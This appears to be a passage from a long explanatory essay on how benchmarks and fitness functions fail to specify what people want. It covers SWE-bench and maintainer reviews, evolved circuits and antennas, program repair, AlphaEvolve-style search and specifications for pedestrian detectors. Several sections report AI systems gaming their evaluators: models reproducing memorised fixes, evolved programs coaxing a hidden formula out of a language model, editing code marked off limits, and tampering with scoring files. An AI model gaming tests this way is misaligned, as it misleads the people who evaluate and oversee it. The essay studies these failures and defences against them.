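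The best-known measure of this kind is SWE-bench, which researchers released in 2023. Each problem is a real bug report or feature request, called an issue, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system gets the issue and the project's code, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch must pass every test in a set that the system has no access to. Some of these tests failed before the original human fix and passed after it. Others passed both before and after, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and selected 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests, which became SWE-bench Verified.

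METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared automated tests with human review. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects outside SWE-bench. Its code passed the project's tests 38 per cent of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. One also failed to do what the task required, which the tests should have caught. The researchers estimated that the passing patches needed an average of 26 minutes' more work, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours.

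That study was small, and its reviewers did not work on the projects. In March, METR (2026) published a larger one based on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its reviewers were four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

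The maintainers followed their normal procedure as far as possible and did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. In the main analysis, they saw only patches that had passed the automated tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected the others. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so the researchers also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of these. On average, they rated the human patches about 90 per cent of the way to acceptable, so most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches.

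On average, the share of AI patches that the maintainers would merge was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided the merge rates by 0.68, so that a model as good as the human developers would score 100 per cent. This reduced the gap to 24.2 points. These gaps imply that about 58 per cent of the patches passed the tests and about 23 per cent would have been merged, or 33 per cent after the adjustment.

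The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, so the maintainers' true approval rate for such human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 per cent. The adjusted gap would then be between about 16 and 29 points, so it is unlikely to disappear. The result also held when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80 per cent of the way to acceptable.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions, which ordinary tests do not measure. They rejected others for breaking unrelated code or not fixing the reported problem, even though these patches had passed tests designed to detect such failures. With each newer model, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, more of the problems either disappeared or concerned only quality.

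The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or its reviewer was stricter than most.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments from a maintainer and revises the code. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without some of their usual automatic checks and may have recognised the human patches from their projects' history. All five models are now more than a year old.

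The merge rates appeared to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR considers this weak evidence, because the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included only models that had been the best available at release. The forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* concluded from the merge rates that the models had not improved at programming for over a year, but five models are too few to support that. The post acknowledges that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for anything newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

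The closest newer evidence is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. It continues an earlier version in which maintainers wrote criteria for deciding whether a patch could be merged. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 per cent. These scores are weighted totals across many criteria, with a zero for any patch that fails an essential one, so they are not merge rates. The tasks are also larger than those in the previous version, on which Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 per cent. The results suggest that much stronger models than the ones METR tested still have difficulty meeting maintainers' standards.

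A maintainer's approval is itself a proxy for whether the code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by AI agents that were supposed to make software faster. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine gave no significant improvement or made the software slower on the main task tested. Only about one in nine of the agents' fixes included a test of speed. A maintainer can see at a glance that code is untidy, but has to run it to find out how fast it is, so measurement is a better test of speed than expert judgment.

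### When the tests reject good work

The METR studies mainly show tests accepting patches that people would reject, but tests can also reject good patches. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported on 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 problems (59.4 per cent).

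In 49 of these problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of one particular solution. One issue asked pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to include type information in its diagrams. The human developer had written a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests tried to load a function with that name, although the issue never mentioned it. A programmer who solved the problem correctly but gave the function another name would fail the tests.

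In another 26, the tests were too wide: they checked for things the description had not requested. For example, a developer of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs in a single patch. The benchmark's description covered only one, but its tests covered all three. AI models often fixed the described bug and failed because of the other two. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

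METR found far fewer wrongful rejections. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16 per cent of the full benchmark, and METR's 27 issues were not a random sample. But OpenAI's finding weakens METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. If they would have merged a tenth of those patches, METR's adjusted gap would fall by about 6 points, to 18. The tests would still be too lenient overall, though too strict on some problems.

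OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

These faults all arose because the people who built the benchmarks took tests that developers had written to check their own solutions and used them to grade everybody else's. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, calls the result a specification-oracle gap and wrote a program to detect it. In the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 of 98 tasks had at least one test that depended on a name or file location that the description did not give and nobody could reasonably infer. Parts of the software with such a test failed in 80.6 per cent of runs, compared with 48.4 per cent for similar parts without one.

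Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of the AI systems, so a faulty benchmark can still show which system is better, though it is less reliable as a measure of how good each one is. In four other benchmarks Ding examined, the gap affected at least a third of the tasks whose descriptions came from release notes or AI-written summaries, but almost none of the tasks that people had screened or written to match the tests.

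Engineers can reduce false acceptances by adding tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method in which an AI agent writes new tests until a correct patch passes and a deliberately altered one fails. The new tests may be too narrow, because the easiest way to tell the two patches apart may be some irrelevant detail of the correct one. The agent's instructions warn against this, but somebody still has to judge whether a detail is irrelevant.

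*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes publishing rankings of coding systems only with a record of how people checked the benchmark. The record would list the hidden requirements in the tests and give a second score for any subset of problems with fewer faults. A buyer could then see how much of a score depends on the faulty tests, though the record would not repair them.

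### How a proxy loses its value

Like reward models, automated tests can become misleading when developers train a system to pass them. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patches a system writes are good, and that the tests pass 95 per cent of the good patches and 20 per cent of the bad ones. Then 57 good patches and 8 bad ones pass, so the system scores 65 per cent, and about 88 per cent of the passing patches are good.

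The developers now train the system to pass more tests. It still writes 60 good patches, but 80 per cent of its bad ones now pass. The score rises to 89 per cent, because 57 good patches and 32 bad ones pass. Only 64 per cent of the passing patches are good, so a pass gives a buyer much weaker evidence of a good patch than before, even though the tests have not changed.

A related problem, which Roth and colleagues call specification overfitting, occurs when developers improve a system's score on a particular measure while making it worse at its main task or on other measures. For example, changing a hate speech detector to protect one group better might make it protect another group less well. Average accuracy can hide the damage if it affects rare cases, such as the child on the toy tractor.

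Of the 74 papers in the review, 62 tried to improve a system's score on some additional measure. Sixteen of those did not check whether this had caused overfitting. Most of the 74 papers gave no advice on how developers should use the measure, and only one gave specific instructions. The review ended in mid-2023, so it does not cover later work.

A system can also do well on a test because it has seen the answers. The projects in SWE-bench are public, and AI companies train their models on public code. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do this for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

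Memorised answers are especially useful when the tests are too narrow. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that setting. A capable programmer who had never seen the project's later code would probably have failed. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 per cent. If nobody could honestly pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent, so much of any further progress would have had to come from problems like these.

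Roth and colleagues suggest keeping some measures out of development. The carmaker could train its detector on mirrored and darkened photographs, for instance, and save foggy ones for the final test. If the detector improves on the darkened photographs but not on the foggy ones, it has probably learned to cope with darkening and little else. This works only if nobody uses the test results to choose between versions. If the engineers pick the best of 50 detectors by their scores in fog, fog becomes part of the target, and they need a new test.

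The team also has to keep consulting the original judge, as with a reward model. After each round of training, maintainers could review 100 randomly chosen patches that passed the tests. This is enough to estimate, within about 10 percentage points, the share of passing patches they would reject.

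## What did evolved designs reveal about gaps in their specifications?

Engineers were optimising designs against incomplete tests long before AI systems wrote code. One method is evolutionary search, which they have used to design circuits, antennas and programs. A search program starts with a population of designs, often random ones, and scores each of them. It keeps the designs with the best scores, makes slightly altered copies of them, scores the copies, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of generations. Horse breeders similarly breed from their fastest animals, but they would also notice if the foals were going blind. The search program selects designs only by their scores, so the fitness function that calculates those scores is the entire specification. A property that raises the score tends to spread even if nobody wants it, and properties that don't affect the score can turn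 out any way.

### Circuits that depended on the laboratory

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that Thompson evolved on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. Thompson used 100 of the cells, which took 1,800 bits to set. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for a 1 kHz tone and 0 volts for a 10 kHz tone, or the reverse, a task many people thought impossible. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock, but Thompson provided none, and a single cell reacts thousands of times too fast to time either tone.

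The search began with 50 random strings of bits. A computer loaded each onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. An earlier score, based only on whether the output was high or low, had failed because it gave no credit for small improvements. Thompson had to adjust the new score to give zero to circuits that merely copied their input to their output, because otherwise the search got stuck on these useless circuits.

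After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson could fix the outputs of all but 32 cells without changing the circuit's behaviour. A few of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed their outputs. They may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The chip's designers had meant the cells to switch cleanly between 0 and 1, but the score didn't require this, and the evolved circuit used them as analogue components.

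The circuit worked across the 10-degree range of temperatures to which the chip was exposed during the search. When Thompson warmed the chip further with a light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output became unsteady. When he moved the best circuit to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson's paper reports no tests on other chips, although popular accounts often say the circuit failed on them.

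*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, in this case at 25 kHz. The circuit had to use ten transistors and none of the capacitors that normally set the timing. Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation could not guide the search at the start. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was just noise.

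Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial, and amplified them. These signals were steady enough to pass for oscillation during the two-millisecond test.

Even the real oscillators had hidden weaknesses. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them.

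The radio and the soldering iron show different kinds of gap. The radio scored well because the score mistakenly rewarded something other than oscillation. The oscillators that needed the soldering iron did what Layzell wanted, but only while it was plugged in, a condition nobody had written down. In Zave and Jackson's formula, the domain assumptions D would have to include that condition.

### An antenna that flew

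NASA's Space Technology 5 mission (ST5) used evolutionary search to design a part for use outside the laboratory. Its three small satellites needed antennas, and Linden, Hornby and colleagues had a list of numerical requirements to work from:

- The signal had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions, at every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from straight up.
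- The voltage standing wave ratio, which measures how much of the signal reflects back instead of passing through the antenna, had to be below 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving. A perfect antenna scores 1.
- The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

The engineers chose an antenna with four identical wire arms, and the search evolved the shape of one arm. A simulator calculated each design's signal strength and reflection, and the score combined them. The resulting antenna met every requirement. Then NASA changed the mission to a much lower orbit, from which the satellites also had to communicate at angles between 0 and 40 degrees.

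The four-armed antenna could not meet the new requirements, because its symmetry left it with no signal straight up. The original requirements had not mentioned that direction, so the weakness had not lowered the design's score. The engineers switched to a single arm and changed how designs were scored. Within a month they had a new antenna, a bent piece of wire that looks like an unfolded paper clip. They confirmed in a test chamber that it met the requirements, and it went into space in March 2006. On a model of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair that a contractor had designed conventionally.

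The ST5 project succeeded because its engineers wrote down and checked more of the intended use, not because its goals were easier to measure. Thompson and Layzell could measure frequency and voltage just as precisely. ST5's requirements described where and how the antenna would work, while the two laboratory scores covered only how a circuit behaved on the bench during a short test. ST5 also used a simulator, so a design could not rely on nearby equipment such as a soldering iron. Simulators have faults too, so it was important to check the design with a chamber test, which the search had not optimised against. The requirements still turned out to be incomplete, but people who understood the new orbit recognised the problem before launch.

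Thompson and Layzell wanted to see what a search would do without the usual rules of circuit design, which would have excluded Thompson's 32-cell circuit. They were also not trying to build products.

### What experts leave unsaid

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected stories of this kind from researchers and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, a search for a lens system produced a design that performed twice as well as the designs other researchers thought were probably the best possible. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

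Lehman and colleagues explain that experts often do not think to exclude solutions they would consider ridiculous. This resembles the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed, in which people discovered their criteria by grading outputs. An optician has to see the thick lens before thinking to limit thickness, but can then immediately write the limit as an ordinary rule that the search can apply from then on.

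The stories cannot show how often searches go wrong, because the researchers chose the most entertaining of 90 submissions. Measuring how often requires a study that checked every result in a set.

### Repairing programs by deleting them

The GenProg system repairs faulty programs by evolution, altering the code and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. In another of Lehman and colleagues' stories, GenProg had to repair a list-sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

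Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked whether such results were exceptional. They examined the published patches from GenProg and two systems that search in other ways, RSRepair and AE. All three systems accept a patch if it passes the tests. Qi and colleagues first checked whether the patched programs gave the right outputs for the tests' own inputs, then whether the patches really fixed the bugs:

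| System | Bugs it reportedly fixed | Bugs with a patch that gave the right test outputs | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported repairs gave wrong outputs even on the test inputs. Some of the tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did give the right outputs, 104 amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a line or making a function return early. Some deletions removed security checks. The systems had a harder task than the totals suggest, because 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the software did, but two or three correct repairs is still a poor result.

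Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality. It produced patches that gave the right test outputs for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, doing at least as well as the other systems on both counts.

They also reran GenProg with better tests on the bugs it had patched incorrectly, and it found no patches. The better tests ruled out incorrect patches but did not help GenProg find correct ones. One likely reason is that GenProg could generate few correct patches. Another is that most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a version that was halfway to a repair scored no better than the original. Thompson had the same problem with a score that recorded only high or low.

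A later system, Prophet, did better by also learning from a large collection of people's past repairs to open-source software. It used what it learned to put the most promising patches first. Qi and colleagues report that Prophet found correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs. The past repairs served as examples, so nobody had to write down what makes a patch look right.

### Breeding with a human judge

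A person's choices can also replace the score altogether. Richard Dawkins popularised this idea in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a program called Biomorphs. It displays a set of line drawings, the user picks one without having to say what makes it attractive, and the program draws altered copies of it for the next choice.

People get tired of judging designs. Hideyuki Takagi treated user fatigue as a central problem in his 2001 review of this method, which researchers call interactive evolution. A person may lose interest after a few hundred designs, while a computer can score millions. Some researchers have trained programs to predict a user's choices and make some of them for the user, much as a reward model does.

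The website Picbreeder spread the work among many people instead. A user sees 15 pictures, chooses the most appealing, and gets a new set descended from them. Anyone can publish a picture, and others can continue breeding from it. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports that more than 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 pictures in seven years, including recognisable cars, butterflies and faces. Small networks of mathematical functions generate the pictures by calculating the brightness of each point, and the networks grow more complex over the generations.

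Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a computer could breed the same pictures again if it knew what to aim for. They chose six pictures from Picbreeder and used the same software, but replaced the human judge with a score for how closely a picture matched the target. The score compared the brightness of each point and the contrast between neighbouring points. Each run had 30,000 generations of 150 pictures, and each target had 20 runs:

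| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

People reached the skull after looking at about 1,100 pictures, at 15 a generation, while each computer run scored 4.5 million without finding it. Even the successful runs had a hidden flaw, because their networks for the simple pattern and the crescent used about three times as many functions as the originals.

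Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that the pictures leading to a target often look nothing like it. The skull's ancestors included pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People kept these because they were appealing in their own right, but selecting by resemblance to a skull would have discarded them. Woolley and Stanley therefore argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would produce worse results. They tried only one measure, so they have not demonstrated this, but it fits the ancestry of the pictures they studied.

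Woolley and Stanley say it would be virtually impossible for a person to breed the skull again from scratch, so the experiment does not show that people are better than computers at reaching a particular target. Users who arrived at Picbreeder with a picture in mind often found the site frustrating. The skull was one success among thousands of pictures, and nobody had asked for it in advance. Choosing what one likes is therefore a good way to specify a picture if any attractive picture will do, but a carmaker that needs a pedestrian detector cannot accept a detector of something else.

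### Language models as the source of variation

In older evolutionary searches, changes were mostly random. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model rewrite the better programs in the population, guided by their scores and the user's advice. The user still supplies the evaluator, a program that runs and scores each candidate. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists uses including scheduling work in data centres and simplifying computer hardware, but notes that such systems can work only in fields that have evaluators.

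Mathematics has many good specifications. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives the example of packing circles. The evolved program proposes where the circles' centres should go. The evaluator rejects malformed answers, calculates how large the circles can be, and returns their radius as the score. If that calculation is right, the packing is valid however strange the program that found it.

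Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answers to most of them and improved on several. They also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if a problem requires a function that is positive everywhere, an evaluator that checks only certain points will accept one that dips below zero between them.

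In another experiment, the evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by sending questions to a second language model that had the formula. The researchers had instructed this model never to reveal the function, but some questions led it to do so. When asked whether the function was periodic, for example, it sometimes included the formula in its reply. The programs that obtained such replies fastest came to score highest. The researchers then allowed only the answers "yes" and "no". This stopped the leak, but the model was a cheap one and often answered wrongly.

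A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows that the score can override a written instruction. The task was to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n-by-n grid while leaving exactly one cell uncovered in every row and column. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for every n, but scored it only when n was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tiling for every perfect square, but its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

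Outside mathematics, evaluators tend to be easier to exploit. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that three of the five evaluators it examined accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In one run on a scheduling problem, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit. Another task was to plan data transfers as cheaply as possible, but the simulator took its prices from the submitted plan instead of the network supplied with the task. Rerunning a plan with false prices produced the same low cost, so only comparing the plan with the original network exposed the problem.

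The missing check can be very simple. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to find better rules for choosing which parts of a text a language model drops from its working memory. Two evolved programs dropped nothing. They returned the whole list of items instead of the limited number the model had room for, and the evaluator did not check the list's length. The researchers added that check, corrected the programs and tested them again. In a later search, a program changed code that comments had marked as off limits, which was possible because OpenEvolve did not enforce the markings. The researchers discarded that program and reported an earlier one.

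### How engineers responded

To keep circuits from depending on a particular chip or its operating conditions, Thompson planned to score every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. The chips could run at the same time, so this would not slow the search.

The ST5 engineers did something similar in simulation. They added random errors to imitate imperfect manufacturing and kept the worse score, according to a bibliography's notes on Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*. Suppose one antenna has a penalty of 1 when built exactly as drawn but 10 when a wire is slightly bent, while another has penalties of 3 and 4. Testing only the exact designs would favour the first antenna, but comparing the worse scores favours the second, which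 tolerates manufacturing errors better.

Thompson acknowledged that no set of chips could cover every combination of conditions, and few engineers would think to include a soldering iron.

Another response is to restrict what the search may produce. The ST5 engineers ruled out branching wires in the second antenna because they had found them hard to make accurately. Conventional circuit designers also restrict their designs, usually by dividing a circuit into modules and limiting how the modules affect one another. Bird and Layzell point out that such restrictions make evolved circuits easier to understand, but also remove the unusual designs that make evolutionary search attractive.

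When the candidates are programs, the engineers also have to protect the evaluator. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved the software that surrounds a language model when it repairs security flaws. One search's perfect score on 30 tasks, against 46.7 out of 100 for the original software, was an artefact. In other runs, some versions of the software had task details written into them. One treated every flaw as the same type of memory error in the same part of the code. The researchers now restore the scoring files before every evaluation, so no candidate can benefit from changing them, and judge security on tasks that the search is not optimising for.

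A new check can also reject good work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had language models write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified problems whose existing tests accepted wrong patches. Of the new tests, 61.9 per cent rejected the patch known to be correct. The researchers therefore count a new test as a repair only if it accepts the correct patch and rejects the wrong one.

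For a few mathematical results, engineers can prove that a solution works in every case instead of testing a sample. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for one geometric problem by testing it on many prime numbers, but the tests didn't show whether it worked for all the others. Two other AI systems then proved that it did and put the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

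Where no proof is possible, someone can inspect the winning designs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called Vesper that does this during the search. After a program passes the evaluator, a separate AI agent reads its code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper does not breed from programs the agent flags, so only exploits the agent misses can spread through the population.

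Inspection also works only for faults that an inspector can see. An optician can reject a 20-metre lens from the drawing, but nobody could have told by looking at Layzell's oscillators that some of them worked only while a soldering iron was plugged in. To find that out, someone had to unplug the iron.

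## How have engineers specified learned perception?

A carmaker cannot specify in one sentence what a camera must do to find pedestrians, as Thompson could for his circuit and its two tones, so it trains a neural network on photographs that people have labelled. Such networks often work well, but whoever vouches for the car's safety needs something to check them against. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and argue that the labelled photographs cannot replace it.

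Their main reason is that a specification covers cases nobody has tried. "Command full brake pressure whenever the pedal sensor reads full travel" applies to every future press of the pedal, while a set of training photographs gives the correct answers only for the photographs in it. Training also can't replace verification. It adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels on the training photographs, so that match is weak evidence that the network will be right about any other photograph.

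Salay and Czarnecki estimated what engineers lose as a result under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars. The standard assumes, as aerospace practice does, that engineers specify every safety requirement completely and check each stage of the design against the stage before. It recommends a long list of methods for doing so. Salay and Czarnecki worked out what share of these methods engineers can still use when something is missing, giving double weight to the highly recommended ones:

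| | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can follow how the program works | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but nobody can follow how the program works | 26% | 97% |

A learned pedestrian detector normally has both problems, so a method is useful only if it works despite both. At most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods meet that condition.

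If people could understand how the network works, they could partly make up for the missing specification. Salay and Czarnecki point out that everybody is an expert on pedestrians, so an engineer reading the network's logic could spot a bad step without a written rule.

### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the specification gap in autonomous systems a "semantic gap" and give three causes. First, a city street contains more kinds of road user than anyone can list, and new kinds keep appearing. Second, the system is complicated and hard to predict. Third, it takes over decisions that people used to make. A car with no driver to fall back on needs instructions for every situation, including those in which no completely safe action exists. Burton and colleagues trace gaps in moral responsibility and legal liability to the same causes.

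Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning moves the difficulty of specification rather than removing it. Engineers no longer have to work out a specification, but they have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. For example, a network might give an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it might give 26 per cent for a pedestrian and 67 per cent for a road sign. To show that this network is good enough, somebody has to decide, and so in a sense specify, how often such a lapse may happen and how long it may last.

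### Doing without the word

Sometimes the carmaker does not need to define "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki suggest replacing a requirement that engineers cannot specify with a stricter one that they can. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, and engineers can program obstacle detection in the ordinary way, using radar and laser scanners (lidar). Nobody then has to decide whether the child on the toy tractor counts as a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki note that this fails if the car must hit one of two obstacles and has to identify which is a person.

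Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) raise a more everyday objection in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. An emergency braking system should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle ahead. The system cannot tell the two apart from a laser signal alone, and a car that stopped for everything would be hardly usable. The stricter requirement therefore works better for a slow delivery robot than for a car in traffic.

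### Measures, thresholds and context

If engineers have to keep the word in the specification, they can specify how often the detector must be right. Berry argues that a specification for such a system consists of the measures people use to evaluate it, the values they will accept, and the facts about its use that make those values acceptable.

Berry's example is a detector that picks out images containing stop signs. It receives 1,000 images, 200 of which contain a sign, and returns 400, 190 of which contain one. Its recall, the share of the images with signs that it found, is 190/200, or 95 per cent. Its precision, the share of the images it returned that contain a sign, is 190/400, or 47.5 per cent.

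These scores might suit a company that is collecting pictures of stop signs to train another system. Its staff can look through the 400 images and throw out the 210 wrong ones, which is much quicker than searching all 1,000. In a car, nobody has time to check the answers. The detector reported a sign in 210 of the 800 images that had none, so the car would keep braking for no reason and the drivers behind might run into it. Berry makes the use part of the specification because the same scores can be acceptable for one use and not for another.

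Berry suggests setting the thresholds by measuring how well people do the same task. He guesses that people would score about 99 per cent on both measures for stop signs, and says a detector must at least match people's recall in either use. If the guess is right, the example's 95 per cent is too low even for sorting photographs.

In the Zave–Jackson formula, the requirement R becomes "return only images that contain stop signs, as well as a human would". The measures and thresholds form the specification S, and the domain assumptions D include the assumption that the training images represent the images the system will receive. R no longer follows from S and D by reasoning alone, so engineers have to support the whole formula with evidence.

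This gives a buyer grounds for refusing a bad detector, which a folder of training photographs does not. Engineers must still decide what to do with a detector that narrowly misses one threshold and easily beats the rest. Berry also says that a car whose detector matches people on both measures will have no more accidents than a human driver, but this does not follow, because recall counts all misses equally, however much harm they do. People who miss one sign in 100 may mostly miss faded signs on empty roads, while a detector with the same recall might miss every sign that has a sticker on it.

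### Human eyesight as the benchmark

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, also compare the system with people, but they look at how each performs as image quality declines. They require that a change to an image not affect the system's decision if it does not affect a person's. This is a form of metamorphic testing, but Hu and colleagues measured how much change people tolerate instead of leaving testers to guess.

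Hu and colleagues chose eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, brightness and random noise, using a catalogue of hazards for computer vision. About 2,000 people recruited online saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. The researchers used a formula to score how much worse each altered picture would look to a person, from 0 for no visible loss to 1. For each kind of change, they found the score at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. It was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for blur and 0.48 for shifts in colour.

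Each limit becomes a requirement that a computer can check. For frost, the system's accuracy on pictures altered by up to 0.84 must be no lower than on the originals. A second version, with its own limit, requires only that the system's answers stay the same, so testers can apply it to pictures that nobody has labelled. For each kind of change, people made 5,000 judgements of altered pictures, which took less than 17 minutes of looking in total.

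Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers and found failures that existing methods had missed. One of them, ResNet50, failed the requirement for random noise, though the evidence against it was slight. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. It failed because the test requires 95 per cent confidence that accuracy has not dropped at all. A classifier whose true accuracy had not changed would fail about 19 times in 20. Putting the burden of proof on the supplier makes sense for safety, but the test would need to allow some drop in accuracy to give the supplier a fair chance of passing.

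Each limit applies only to one task and one source of images. People's limit for frost was 0.84 on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet collection and 0.61 on the tiny, coarse pictures in CIFAR-10. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with its own cameras, and with pedestrians instead of cars.

As with other metamorphic tests, a system can pass while being wrong most of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier meets the requirement even though it gets only a third of the pictures right, both before and after a change in brightness.

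### Data as the specification

Engineers who cannot write the rule may still be able to specify the examples. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose treating the test data as the specification of what the system must do, and the training data as the specification of its design. Developers usually gather one collection of images and split it in two. The test images then resemble the training images, but nobody knows whether either set resembles the road. Under the proposal, developer and client would agree on the test data before the work begins. The paper illustrates this with invented figures:

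| Conditions | Share of test images | Pedestrians correctly classified | Vehicles correctly classified |
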